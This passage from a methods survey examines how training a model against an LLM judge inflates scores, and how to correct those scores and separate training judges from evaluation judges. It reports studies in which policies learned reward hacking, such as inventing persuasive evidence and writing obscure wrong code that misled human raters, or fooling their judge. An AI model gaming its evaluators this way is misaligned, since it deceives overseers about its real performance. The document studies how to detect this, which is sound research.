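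The experts may not have agreed closely with one another either. All three preferred the trained policy's plan on 31 goals and the untrained policy's on 2. If each expert had independently preferred the trained policy's plan 70% of the time, those numbers would be about 34 and 3. The comparison is rough because some scores were tied. Still, the jury's weak agreement with the experts on single goals could be due as much to the subjectivity of the task as to the jury's errors.

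A reported gain is an average over many prompts, so a judge that is unreliable on single answers can still get the average right. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on fine-tuning models to individual users' tastes, found that simulated users reproduced the broad preferences of 497 participants between models. The simulated users predicted individual participants' rankings better than chance, but less well than a baseline set by how consistent the participants' own rankings were.

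Averaging did not make the three jurors agree on the research plans, however, and experts judged only the machine-learning plans. The researchers trained another policy on goals from medical papers, and GPT-5-Thinking preferred its plans to the untrained policy's in 60.7% of comparisons, Gemini in 69.1% and Claude in only 28.5%. On the machine-learning plans, the experts' figure was closer to GPT-5-Thinking's and Gemini's than to Claude's. That is some reason to trust those two on medical plans as well, but not a strong one, since medical researchers may want different things from a plan.

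How a judge's scores compare with human raters' scores also depends on who wrote the baseline answers. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model judge scored model-written feedback higher than human raters did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. A judge with this bias would exaggerate a policy's lead over human writers even if the policy had not been trained against it.

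### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Human raters found real gains from AI feedback in 2023. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 Large compare pairs of answers, fitted a reward model to its choices, and used that reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 policy. They trained a second policy the same way on human preferences. Human evaluators then ranked the policies' answers to held-out prompts, with no ties allowed.

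| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over the starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback over the starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The differences between the two kinds of feedback were not statistically significant. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% before either.

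Lee and colleagues also tried weaker judges. When the small PaLM 2 model supplied the labels for summaries, people still preferred the trained policy to the starting one 68% of the time. In another version, the small model replaced the reward model and scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training. For helpful dialogue, this judge was the checkpoint that training started from, and people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. Training a model on scores from its own starting checkpoint can therefore produce a gain that people recognise.

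The small judge agreed with people's choices between two summaries 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large. Yet the policies trained on the two judges' labels did about equally well, and the three-point difference was not significant. The derivation predicts this if many of the small judge's extra errors were unsystematic, because training can't exploit errors that have no pattern.

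These win rates all come from people, so they measure the true gain, as far as people can see it, but not the inflation. Lee and colleagues found that both kinds of training produced longer answers, but both policies still beat the starting policy after adjusting for length. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after correcting for length.

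An April 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still interprets the results as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. It adds that bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort what the policy learns, as can answers unlike those the judge handles well.

### Crowdworkers and the simulated gain

*AlpacaFarm* allows a direct estimate of inflation because both people and the simulated annotators graded the policy trained on the simulated annotators' labels. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 crowdworkers a qualification test and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. (A later passage gives the number kept as 13.) The crowdworkers compared each policy's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 prompts. All the trained policies below used the same reinforcement learning method.

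| Source of the training labels | Win rate according to crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with random flips | 43% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

The policy in the second row gained 10.1 points of win rate with the simulated annotators but lost about 1 point with the crowdworkers. The simulated gain was therefore inflated by roughly 11 points, if a point of win rate means the same for both groups.

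For reinforcement learning, the paper's main table lists a simulated win rate of 46.8% beside a human win rate of 55.1%. The two numbers describe different policies, one trained on simulated labels and the other on crowdworkers' labels, so the gap between them doesn't show that the simulation was too strict.

The third row is more encouraging. Human raters found a gain of about 6 points from further training against GPT-4, about half the gain from the crowdworkers' labels. GPT-4's own grades couldn't show whether that training was still helping.

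The standard checks on the simulated annotators did not reveal the problem. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. When the researchers ranked eleven systems, some of them trained separately in each setting, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98. A judge can therefore match a typical person on ordinary pairs and rank training methods correctly, but still badly overstate the gain of a policy trained against it.

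### One model as writer and judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found a similar disagreement without training the model. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 student-written college application essays over five rounds. In each round, one instance scored the essay and suggested changes, and another made the edits. They also varied how many earlier rounds each instance could see, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4.

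The researchers also hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities. Three annotators graded each essay with the same rubric the model had used, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay from one sequence of edits.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then stayed high, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric where both scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the annotators' scores stopped rising after one round or fell towards the end. GPT-4 also scored its own essays too generously, but the annotators' scores for them rose in the later rounds.

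A fresh instance of GPT-3.5, which graded each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the annotators'. The gap between judge and annotators also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge could see different numbers of earlier rounds. So most of the inflation seems to have come from the shared conversation. Grading in a new session doesn't solve the problem for a trained policy, though. In Zhou's maths experiment, the judge graded every answer afresh and still accepted the wrong answers that training had taught the policy to write.

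### Raters who approve wrong answers

So far, human raters have been the standard for evaluating AI judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human raters too, on tasks with known answers. One model, built on Llama 2 7B, answered questions about long passages and argued for the answer it chose. Another, built on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, wrote programs.

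For the passage questions, the researchers used two reward models as training judges. One had learned from people's ratings of arguments on this kind of task, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed its two simplest tests. The researchers chose this because raters in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

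The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students experienced in Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. The raters didn't know which outputs came from the trained policy, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
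|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely rose in any of the three settings, so nearly all of the increase in approval didn't reflect better answers. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase, because raters used the full three minutes on passage questions both before and after training, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

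The trained policies had become better at defending wrong answers. On the passage questions, both the trained and untrained policies invented evidence, but the trained policy's inventions, such as statistics, were more convincing, and its arguments were no longer self-contradictory. The trained programming policy's wrong programs were harder to read and passed all of the three to five tests a rater typically wrote, although the policy had never seen those tests.

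As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with a reward for actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the original rewards, which imitated people's judgments or, for programming, the way people check programs, caused the problem. The policies seem to have learned to exploit errors that the rewards shared with the raters. Rushed judgments in the original ratings can't be the whole cause, because the people whose ratings trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit.

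None of these rewards came from a prompted language model, so the study doesn't show how often a policy trained against such a judge would deceive people. Liu and colleagues' policy, which was trained against a judge copied from GPT-OSS-120B, deceived GPT-4.1 but not the researchers who read its answers. People may find it harder to notice errors that a judge learned from people than errors peculiar to language models, but two studies are too few to establish this.

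### When a human verdict settles the question

People also share some preferences with AI judges that were not trained directly on human judgments. Crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, compared with 64% for the simulated annotators. The crowdworkers also preferred answers with lists 69% of the time. They gave a 7-billion-parameter policy a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% against 52.9%, probably because ChatGPT's answers had a length limit. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which raters approved flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or flattering.

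Because of these shared tastes, a flat or falling human verdict is stronger evidence than a rising one, as with a reference judge. In *AlpacaFarm*, for example, the policy had learned to write much longer answers, which the crowdworkers tended to like, but they still didn't prefer its answers to the starting policy's. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is small enough to rule out a real gain of 10 points but not one of 3.

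A rise in human approval is convincing when the raters have the time and knowledge to find mistakes and the study controls for length. The experts who judged the research plans had 45 minutes for each pair, did not automatically approve plans on feasibility or clarity, and compared plans written under the same word limit. They judged that the step-100 policy wrote better machine-learning plans, but it is still unknown whether those plans would have led to better research.

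When a question has a correct answer, human approval is weak evidence that the model got it right, and a developer should check the answers instead. Wen and colleagues could tell that their raters were wrong only because they had the correct answers. Without them, a 14-point rise in approval would have looked like successful training, and reading a sample of outputs might not have helped, since the readers could have been misled in the same way.

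Small samples also limit human evaluations. Yuan and colleagues' blind votes supported GPT-4's judgment of their self-rewarding model, but covered only 50 prompts. With that few, an even split between two models has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the votes can confirm a large gain but can't measure its size precisely.

Larger samples cost money. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to have crowdworkers evaluate one model on 805 short prompts, about 30 cents a prompt. Expert judgment of long answers takes far more time, and the 225 hours spent on research plans covered only two policies in one field. Goel, Hazra and colleagues had the resources for only one such comparison, at the end of the project, and relied on Claude Sonnet 4 for every decision before that.

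## Correcting a judge's score with human labels

Human labels are expensive, but fewer are needed when people label a random sample of the outputs and a judge scores all of them. The sample shows how often the judge errs and in which direction, and a formula then removes the average effect of those errors from the judge's score. The labels can also come from unit tests or known answers. The correction works only if the judge errs on the labelled outputs as it does on the rest, and training a model against the judge changes the errors the judge makes on that model's outputs.

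### Reversing a pass-or-fail judge's errors

The pass-rate identity used earlier gives a judge's pass rate from the policy's accuracy and the judge's two error rates. Solving it for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Its denominator measures how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones, and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts both equally often.

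In Zhou's experiment, a small Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts about maths answers. Before training, the model accepted 71.6% of its answers, including 96.4% of the correct ones and 65.1% of the wrong ones. With these rates, the formula gives (0.716 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651), or about 0.21, which is the model's true accuracy.

A developer would normally estimate the two rates from a labelled sample, so the corrected figure inherits that sample's noise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance:

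variance = [P(1 − P)/N + (1 − A)² F(1 − F)/w + A² T(1 − T)/c] / (T − F)².

P is the pass rate over N judged answers, A is the corrected accuracy, and T and F are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, estimated from c correct and w wrong labelled answers. Because the formula divides by the square of the discrimination, correcting a weak judge takes more data. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also tried the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models, although the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

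### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that also works for ratings and rubric scores. In the earlier notation, J is the judge's score and Q is quality, here as people label it. The estimate is

mean of J over N unlabelled outputs − mean of (J − Q) over n labelled outputs,

and its variance is Var(J − Q)/n + Var(J)/N. Judge scores are cheap, so N can be large and the first term dominates. Labels alone would give a variance of Var(Q)/n, so the judge helps only if its error varies less than quality does. The average size of the error doesn't matter, because the formula subtracts it. In one of the paper's examples, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the help of an image classifier, and 449 without it.

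A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's scores by a weight in both parts of the formula. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even with a biased judge, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as using the labels alone. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that as the judge's discrimination approaches zero, so does the best weight, and the method relies more and more on the labels.

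### Old labels and a new policy

Both corrections assume that the errors measured on the labelled outputs also hold for the outputs being scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues allow the proportion of correct answers to differ between the two sets, but assume that the judge's rate of accepting correct answers is the same in both, as is its rate of accepting wrong answers. Their reason is that developers commonly use the same judge and prompt for both sets.

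Training against a judge changes those rates even when the judge and prompt stay fixed. In the mildest of Zhou's three runs, the true-positive and false-positive rates after training were 0.965 and 0.906, so with accuracy at 0.20 the judge passes about 0.918 of the model's answers. A developer who still uses the old rates would estimate accuracy as (0.918 − 0.651) / 0.313, or about 0.85.

| Method | Estimate before training | Estimate after training | Gain |
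|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Error-rate correction with the old rates | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the old average error | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Either method with labels from each policy | 0.21 | 0.20 | −0.01 |

The outdated error-rate correction is worse than no correction because it triples a false gain. Outdated prediction-powered inference subtracts the same number from both scores, so it leaves the false gain unchanged.

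*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives a short proof of the first result. If a developer knows the old policy's accuracy and corrects the new policy's score with the old rates, the error equals the part of the pass rate that comes from the changed rates, divided by the old discrimination. In Zhou's case, the error is 0.204 / 0.313, or 0.65.

Li also measured the effect on 20 pairs of successive versions of coding agents, using 250 programming issues and three judges. The repositories' own tests decided whether each fix worked. The raw judge scores misstated the difference between two versions by 3.8 points on average, and correcting them with the older version's error rates increased this error to 19.5 points. Although the agents had not trained against the judges, all three judges accepted a larger share of the failed fixes from more capable agents, so error rates measured on one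 version were wrong for the next. GPT-6 Sol, for example, accepted between 2% and 69% of failed fixes, depending on the agent.

Fiedler compared two unrelated models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral Large was the judge. Correcting its scores with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points. The judge's discrimination on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, and Fiedler advises doubting every estimate when a judge is that poor.

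Old labels can in principle be reweighted. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to cases where the mix of outputs changes by a known ratio but the correct label for each output stays the same. Training a policy is such a case, because it doesn't change whether a particular answer is correct. A developer with both models can calculate the ratio, which is the answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting one.

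But reweighting puts nearly all the weight on a few old answers. By a standard approximation, n reweighted labels are worth at most n / exp(KL) fresh ones, where KL is the divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy. At the divergence of best-of-16 selection, about 1.8, each old label is worth at most a sixth of a fresh one. At a divergence of 10, it would take at least about 22,000 old labels to match one fresh label. Reweighting might therefore save some labelling after light training, but not after a long run.

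### How many labels a useful interval needs

With the new rates, the error-rate correction returns the right answer for Zhou's trained model, but its denominator has shrunk from 0.313 to 0.059. If the false-positive rate estimated from the labelled sample were 0.896 instead of 0.906, the corrected accuracy would be 0.32, and if it were 0.916, the corrected accuracy would be 0.04.

The variance formulas give the number of labels needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points. The figures below use Zhou's rates and assume unlimited judge scores and a random sample for labelling.

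| Method | Labels before training | Labels after training |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, no judge | 250 | 250 |
| Error-rate correction | 2,900 | 33,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 410 | 330 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 230 | 240 |

After training, the error-rate correction needs over a hundred times as many labels as ignoring the judge would. Choosing the best split of labels between correct and wrong answers would only reduce the number needed from 33,000 to about 32,000. Even if the developer knew both of the judge's error rates exactly, the interval would be about plus or minus 25 points with judged answers to only the 1,319 test questions in Zhou's experiment.

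PPI++ is the only method in the table that beats human labels alone, and it saves few labels. The share it saves is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and correctness. Training lowered that correlation from 0.28 to 0.09, so the saving fell from 8% to less than 1%.

The judge that solved each problem before seeing the policy's answer accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones. At those rates PPI++ would save roughly 90% of the labels, so the judge's quality matters much more here than the choice of formula.

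Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out a condition for the error-rate correction to beat human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time when the policy's accuracy is 50%, the most favourable case, and at least 89% of the time when the policy's accuracy is 20%. None of the seven judges they checked on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction beats labels alone depends on the task as well as the judge.

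### Labelling both policies

A developer should therefore label a fresh random sample of outputs from both the trained policy and the starting policy, because the gain is the difference between their scores and both scores contain errors. In Zhou's experiment, accuracy didn't change, but correcting only the trained model's score would make it appear to fall 52 points, from the starting policy's raw 0.72 to the trained model's corrected 0.20. Labels from an earlier training run or checkpoint can't be reused, because the judge's error rates keep changing as the policy does.

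Estimating the difference between two policies also takes more labels than estimating one policy's score. With separate prompts for the two policies, the variances add, and an interval of plus or minus 5 points takes about 500 labels for each policy. Using the same prompts for both takes fewer labels, because the policies tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, 250 prompts are enough, with one label for each policy's answer. Zhou's exact-match reward raised accuracy by 3 points, and distinguishing a gain of that size from zero would take around 700 prompts.

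The judge helps less when comparing two policies than when scoring one. Two versions of a policy agree on most prompts, and those prompts carry no information about the difference between them. Li measured this on 1,106 web-agent runs that experts had marked as successes or failures. With PPI++, each label was as useful, on average, as 1.64 labels without the judge for estimating one agent's success rate, but only 1.30 for comparing two agents. On the coding agents, with 80 labelled issues, adding the judge narrowed the interval by 5%, equivalent to about 10% more labels.

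On open-ended tasks, most of the effort in human labeling is reading. Each expert had 45 minutes for a pair of research plans, and at that rate one reader would need about 190 hours for 250 pairs. That may be worth doing once, for the result a developer intends to publish, but hardly at every checkpoint.

The correction also can't be more accurate than its labels, because it replaces the judge's errors with those of the people who labelled the sample. If training has taught the policy to mislead people, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study, the corrected score will still show a false gain.

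### What the correction papers have tested

The papers on correcting judges have mostly tested models that were not trained against the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues used chat models from 2023. The closest case is Alpaca-13B, which learned from text written by an OpenAI model and was then judged by GPT-4.1-mini, but no judge had rewarded it during training. They also drew each model's labelled comparisons from the same pool as its test comparisons, so they could not test what happens when the labels are out of date. Fiedler used two released models, and Li used public coding agents. Li's 19.5 points came from ordinary version changes, and deliberate optimisation against the judge could well have a worse effect.

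Two other methods from 2026 try to get more out of the labels a developer already has:

- *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) scores a new model from judge comparisons, combined with past human comparisons of older models. It finds that no number of extra judge comparisons can remove the uncertainty in the human scores. Its experiments used Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench.
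- *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. This could help if the labelled sample includes the kinds of answer that the trained policy now writes, which a sample from the starting policy may not.

Kenton and colleagues came closest to a test on trained policies, but they only measured the judge's agreement with an answer checker and did not correct its scores. They froze the judge during reinforcement learning and defined reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the checker's. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the same correlation that determines how many labels PPI++ can save, so it also shows how useful the judge still is to a developer who wants to correct its scores.

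Fiedler recommends that papers state whether a judge's scores are raw or corrected, how many labels the correction used, and whether those labels came from each model under comparison. They should also report, with intervals, the judge's error rates and how much its discrimination differs from one model to another. That difference is the most useful item when comparing a trained policy with its baseline. In Zhou's experiment it is 0.25, large enough to show that one set of error rates could not be used to correct both policies' scores.

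## Rules for keeping training and evaluation judges apart

Human labels can correct a judge's score only for the outputs that people have time to read, so a research team should also prevent circular scoring. The procedure in this section combines checks from separate studies, and no team seems to have run all of them on one policy.

### Before training

The team starts by listing every model that contributes to the training, including the training judge, any model that supplied its labels, the models that wrote the rubrics and reference answers, and any model whose text the policy will learn from. The evaluation judge should come from a developer that appears nowhere on the list. Writing the list takes a few hours for a team that built its own data, and longer for one that uses public datasets. The bigger drawback is that the list may rule out the judge the team wanted, because OpenAI's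 models wrote or rated so much public training data.

The team should choose the evaluation judge before training, because held-out judges can disagree completely, as two did over the science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A team that has already seen both results will find reasons to believe the more favorable one. Choosing early takes almost no work, since the team only has to write down the judge's version, its prompt and the test questions.

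An evaluation judge of a very different kind from the training judge is usually better than a slightly more accurate one of the same kind, because the check depends on the two making different errors. The evaluation judge still has to tell good answers from bad ones, which the team can test on about a hundred labelled answers. The judge should also grade some answers twice, to show how often its verdict changes. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on testing models for particular applications, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the temperature setting meant to make its output repeatable. The team needs more prompts to make up for this noise.

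### During training

The evaluation judge must not contribute to the reward. It also should not write rubrics, filter training data or pick the settings for the next run, because each of these lets its preferences influence the policy.

Using a judge to decide when to stop training is harder to avoid. Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint is best-of-n selection applied to whole policies. If 31 checkpoints are equally good and each score carries independent noise with a standard error of 1.5 points, the chosen one will score about 3 points too high. Grading it again on new prompts removes this excess but not the judge's systematic errors. A team should therefore use one reference judge to monitor training and save another judge, or human raters, for the final result. Goel, Hazra and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for both monitoring and the final result.

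The training judge and the reference judge should both grade the starting policy and every checkpoint, and the team should plot the two score curves together. If the reference judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises, the team has a reason to stop training. Yang and colleagues also track the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the reference judge rejects, which helps identify particular criteria to examine.

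The two judges have to grade the same answers, because otherwise a difference between their scores could come from the answers. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a framework for rubric grading, used Gemini 3 Flash as both the training judge and the evaluation judge. It scored the starting policy at 0.756 and the policy after 25 steps at 0.795. GPT-5.4-mini then graded both policies as an independent check. The trained policy again scored 0.795, but the starting policy scored 0.772, which cut the gain from 0.039 to 0.023. However, both policies had written new answers for the second judge, and the paper acknowledges that the change could come from the answers as well as from the judge. With only 81 prompts, chance could easily explain the smaller gain. Having GPT-5.4-mini grade the original answers would have ruled out the new answers as a cause.

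### What the second judge costs

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues listed gpt-4o-mini at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. The table below estimates the cost of four jobs, assuming a judge reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 to grade each answer.

| Job | Answers graded | gpt-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a whole training run | 1,000,000 | $750 | $16,500 |
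| 1,000 test prompts at 31 checkpoints | 31,000 | $23 | $510 |
| 300 test prompts at 19 checkpoints | 5,700 | $4 | $94 |
| 1,000 test prompts for the starting and final policies only | 2,000 | $1.50 | $33 |

The million answers match the size of the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. Using the strong judge at 31 checkpoints costs about 3% as much as using it for training, and less than using the cheap judge for training. These estimates assume that the judge marks the whole rubric in one call, as it did for Yang and colleagues. A judge that marks each criterion in a separate call rereads the answer every time, which could multiply the cost several times.

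Evaluation can take up a large share of a budget. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the file conversions they graded. *Beyond Leaderboards* also points out that papers rarely report this cost.

### After training

Next, a judge with no rubric should compare the final policy's answers with the starting policy's. This can reveal a fault in the rubric itself, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues. The comparison needs no new answers, and judging 500 prompts in both orders would cost roughly $17 at the prices above. Two judges from different developers are better than one. If they disagree, people have to settle the question.

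Part of the test should have known answers. A medical team could add a few hundred questions about doses or diagnoses and keep the answers hidden, as in Zhou's audit. Writing good questions takes expert time, but a program can grade the responses. This subset can show that the policy has started giving wrong facts more persuasively, though not whether its essays have improved.

Someone should also read the answers. The reference judge gave a high score to a policy that had stopped doing the task, and Liu and colleagues discovered this only by reading its answers. A habit that appears in 5% of answers has a better than 99% chance of appearing in a random sample of 100. If a careful reader finds no example of a fault in 100 random answers, the fault probably affects fewer than about 3% of all answers. Reading 100 answers at three minutes each takes five hours. The reader should also compare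 early answers with late ones, since a gradual change is hard to notice in a single answer. They should also look at the answers on which the two judges disagree most.

In the final step, people should compare answers from the starting and final policies without knowing which policy wrote which. The order of the answers should be random, and both policies should have the same length limit. With one verdict on each of 250 prompts, the margin of error on an even split is about 6 percentage points. The cost depends mostly on the expertise required, since experts reading long answers cost far more than crowdworkers reading short ones. The verdicts also provide the fresh labels for each policy that are needed to correct the judge's scores.

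A team that can't afford the whole procedure should at least grade the starting and final policies with an unrelated judge and read 100 answers, which takes about $33 and a day's work. This would probably have caught most of the exploited policies described so far, but not a policy whose wrong answers look right.

### What a paper should report

A reader can judge a reported gain only with enough information to see how the training and the evaluation overlapped. A paper should report:

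- the name and exact version of the training judge and the evaluation judge, with their prompts and settings;
- who or what labelled the training data and wrote the rubrics, the reference answers and any text the policy learned from;
- the relation between the two judges, such as a shared developer, base model or teacher;
- the gain under each judge, measured on the same answers and starting from the policy as it was just before training against a judge began;
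- the average answer length before and after training;
- how often the evaluation judge agreed with people on the trained policy's own outputs, with separate rates for good and bad answers.

Naming the judges is enough to expose some cases where the same one was used for training and evaluation. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) says that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 both supplied the reward for factual questions and graded the trained model on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA score is therefore circular, although the judge had the correct answers in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded a second factual benchmark, AA-Omniscience, so that result is better evidence. The paper also warns that a weaker judge may accept long wrong answers and so mislead the training.

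The judge's agreement with people has to be measured on the trained policy's outputs because it can be much higher on an easier mix of outputs. *DoGMaTiQ* describes a test in which Clarke and Dietz compared a model judge's ranking of 75 search systems with a human ranking. The correlation was 0.89 across all 75 systems but only 0.51 across the top 20. The judge could tell good systems from poor ones but was much worse at ordering the good ones. Comparing a policy with a slightly improved version of itself is also this harder kind of task.

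Current papers often leave out this information or never collect it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers from language-processing conferences that used judges on multilingual tasks or on languages with little data. Ten of them never compared their judge with human or known labels, and only one combined the verdicts of several judges. Judges are especially unreliable in these settings, so the figures may not hold for the whole field. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed 284 conference papers in which people evaluated long texts, and found that many also left out important details, such as who the raters were and what they were asked to measure. A paper that relies on a human comparison should therefore describe the raters as fully as the judges.

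### What conferences and laboratories ask for

No conference checklist, benchmark or official evaluation standard seems to require researchers to keep the training judge out of the evaluation. The closest conference rule is a general checklist on responsible research, which accepted papers have had to include as an appendix since the EMNLP conference in 2025 (ACL Rolling Review, 2025, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*). Organisers can reject a paper without review if its entries are false or misleading. The announcement lists the training and evaluation setup among the areas the checklist covers, but not the relation between the training judge and the evaluation judge. Adding a question about that relation would be a small change, since authors already complete the checklist.

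In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) propose a reporting standard that covers prompts and judge configurations. They designed it to let others reproduce an evaluation, but a circular evaluation can also be reproducible.

Benchmarks that fix their judge can encourage circular scoring. A fixed judge makes scores comparable between papers, but a developer who trained on that judge's labels must either report a circular score or switch judges and report one that readers can't compare with other results.

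A system card is the document a laboratory publishes about a new model's capabilities and risks. No 2026 system card seems to disclose whether a grader used for a reported score also supplied training reward. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports that xAI used reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests to improve when the model refuses, and then tested refusals on an internal dataset. The card's description of the training doesn't name the grader. If the same model graded refusals in both training and testing, a good test result would partly reflect what that grader lets through.

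Developer tools can make it easy to use the same judge for training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Graders* documentation describes one grading tool for both evaluation and fine-tuning. This is convenient and harmless when the grader checks for an exact answer. But when the grader is a language model, a developer who defines it once and uses it for both purposes gets a circular score without intending to.

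### The same problem in search

Researchers who evaluate search systems have thought about this longer, because their systems increasingly contain the judge that grades them. Laura Dietz of the University of New Hampshire sets out the argument in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), a more formal version of the essay *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*. Search researchers use model judges to score systems on a leaderboard, and developers build the same or similar judges into those systems to reorder results, filter training data or produce training labels.

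Dietz describes a spiral with four stages:

1. Researchers find that a judge agrees with people on the existing systems, few of which contain a judge, and accept it as an evaluator.
2. Developers then put judges into their systems. This brings real improvements that human assessors confirm.
3. The systems on the leaderboard now share the judge's signal, so the judge's scores partly measure how well a system anticipates the judge. The old agreement with people no longer applies.
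4. Industry and researchers adopt worse systems because they rank higher.

She compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score, but that would not be evidence that it is a perfect search method.

Dietz lists four conditions under which a model judge's scores deserve trust:

- *Independence.* The judge and the system share no model family, prompts or training signals.
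- *Decomposition.* The judge answers narrow questions that people can inspect, and doesn't give one overall grade.
- *Material a model can't guess.* The evaluation rests on human work, such as a list of facts that a good answer must contain, which a model couldn't reproduce from the question alone.
- *Continuous checks.* People judge current systems again in every evaluation cycle.

Independence is probably the closest the published guidance comes to a rule for separating training and evaluation judges, since it refers directly to training signals. Evidence from rubric training gives less support to decomposition. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges marked narrow criteria, and the policies still learned to get credit they hadn't earned. Decomposition makes such errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. For guessable material, *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a post from the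 University of New Hampshire, recommends that people define and verify lists of facts, which a model then matches to the text. It adds that this protects an evaluation only if a model didn't write the lists. Most rubric training wouldn't meet that condition, because models write the rubrics.

Dietz's paper argues that the spiral will happen across a whole field, but it doesn't test this prediction experimentally. Researchers have measured parts of the spiral, including the wrong rankings described earlier, and their results support the third stage better than the fourth. Search systems mostly use a judge to select among results, whereas reinforcement learning puts much more optimization pressure on the judge's errors. Her worry should therefore apply at least as strongly to trained policies.

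Two papers in the same field give more practical guidance. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), the source of those wrong rankings, proposes tests for measuring the damage and several guardrails, including reserving one family of models for evaluation. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) recommends grading every system with the same judge, prompt and settings, and publishing all three. It also recommends using more than one judge and having people check a representative sample, and it advises against using a judge only to fill gaps in human judgments.

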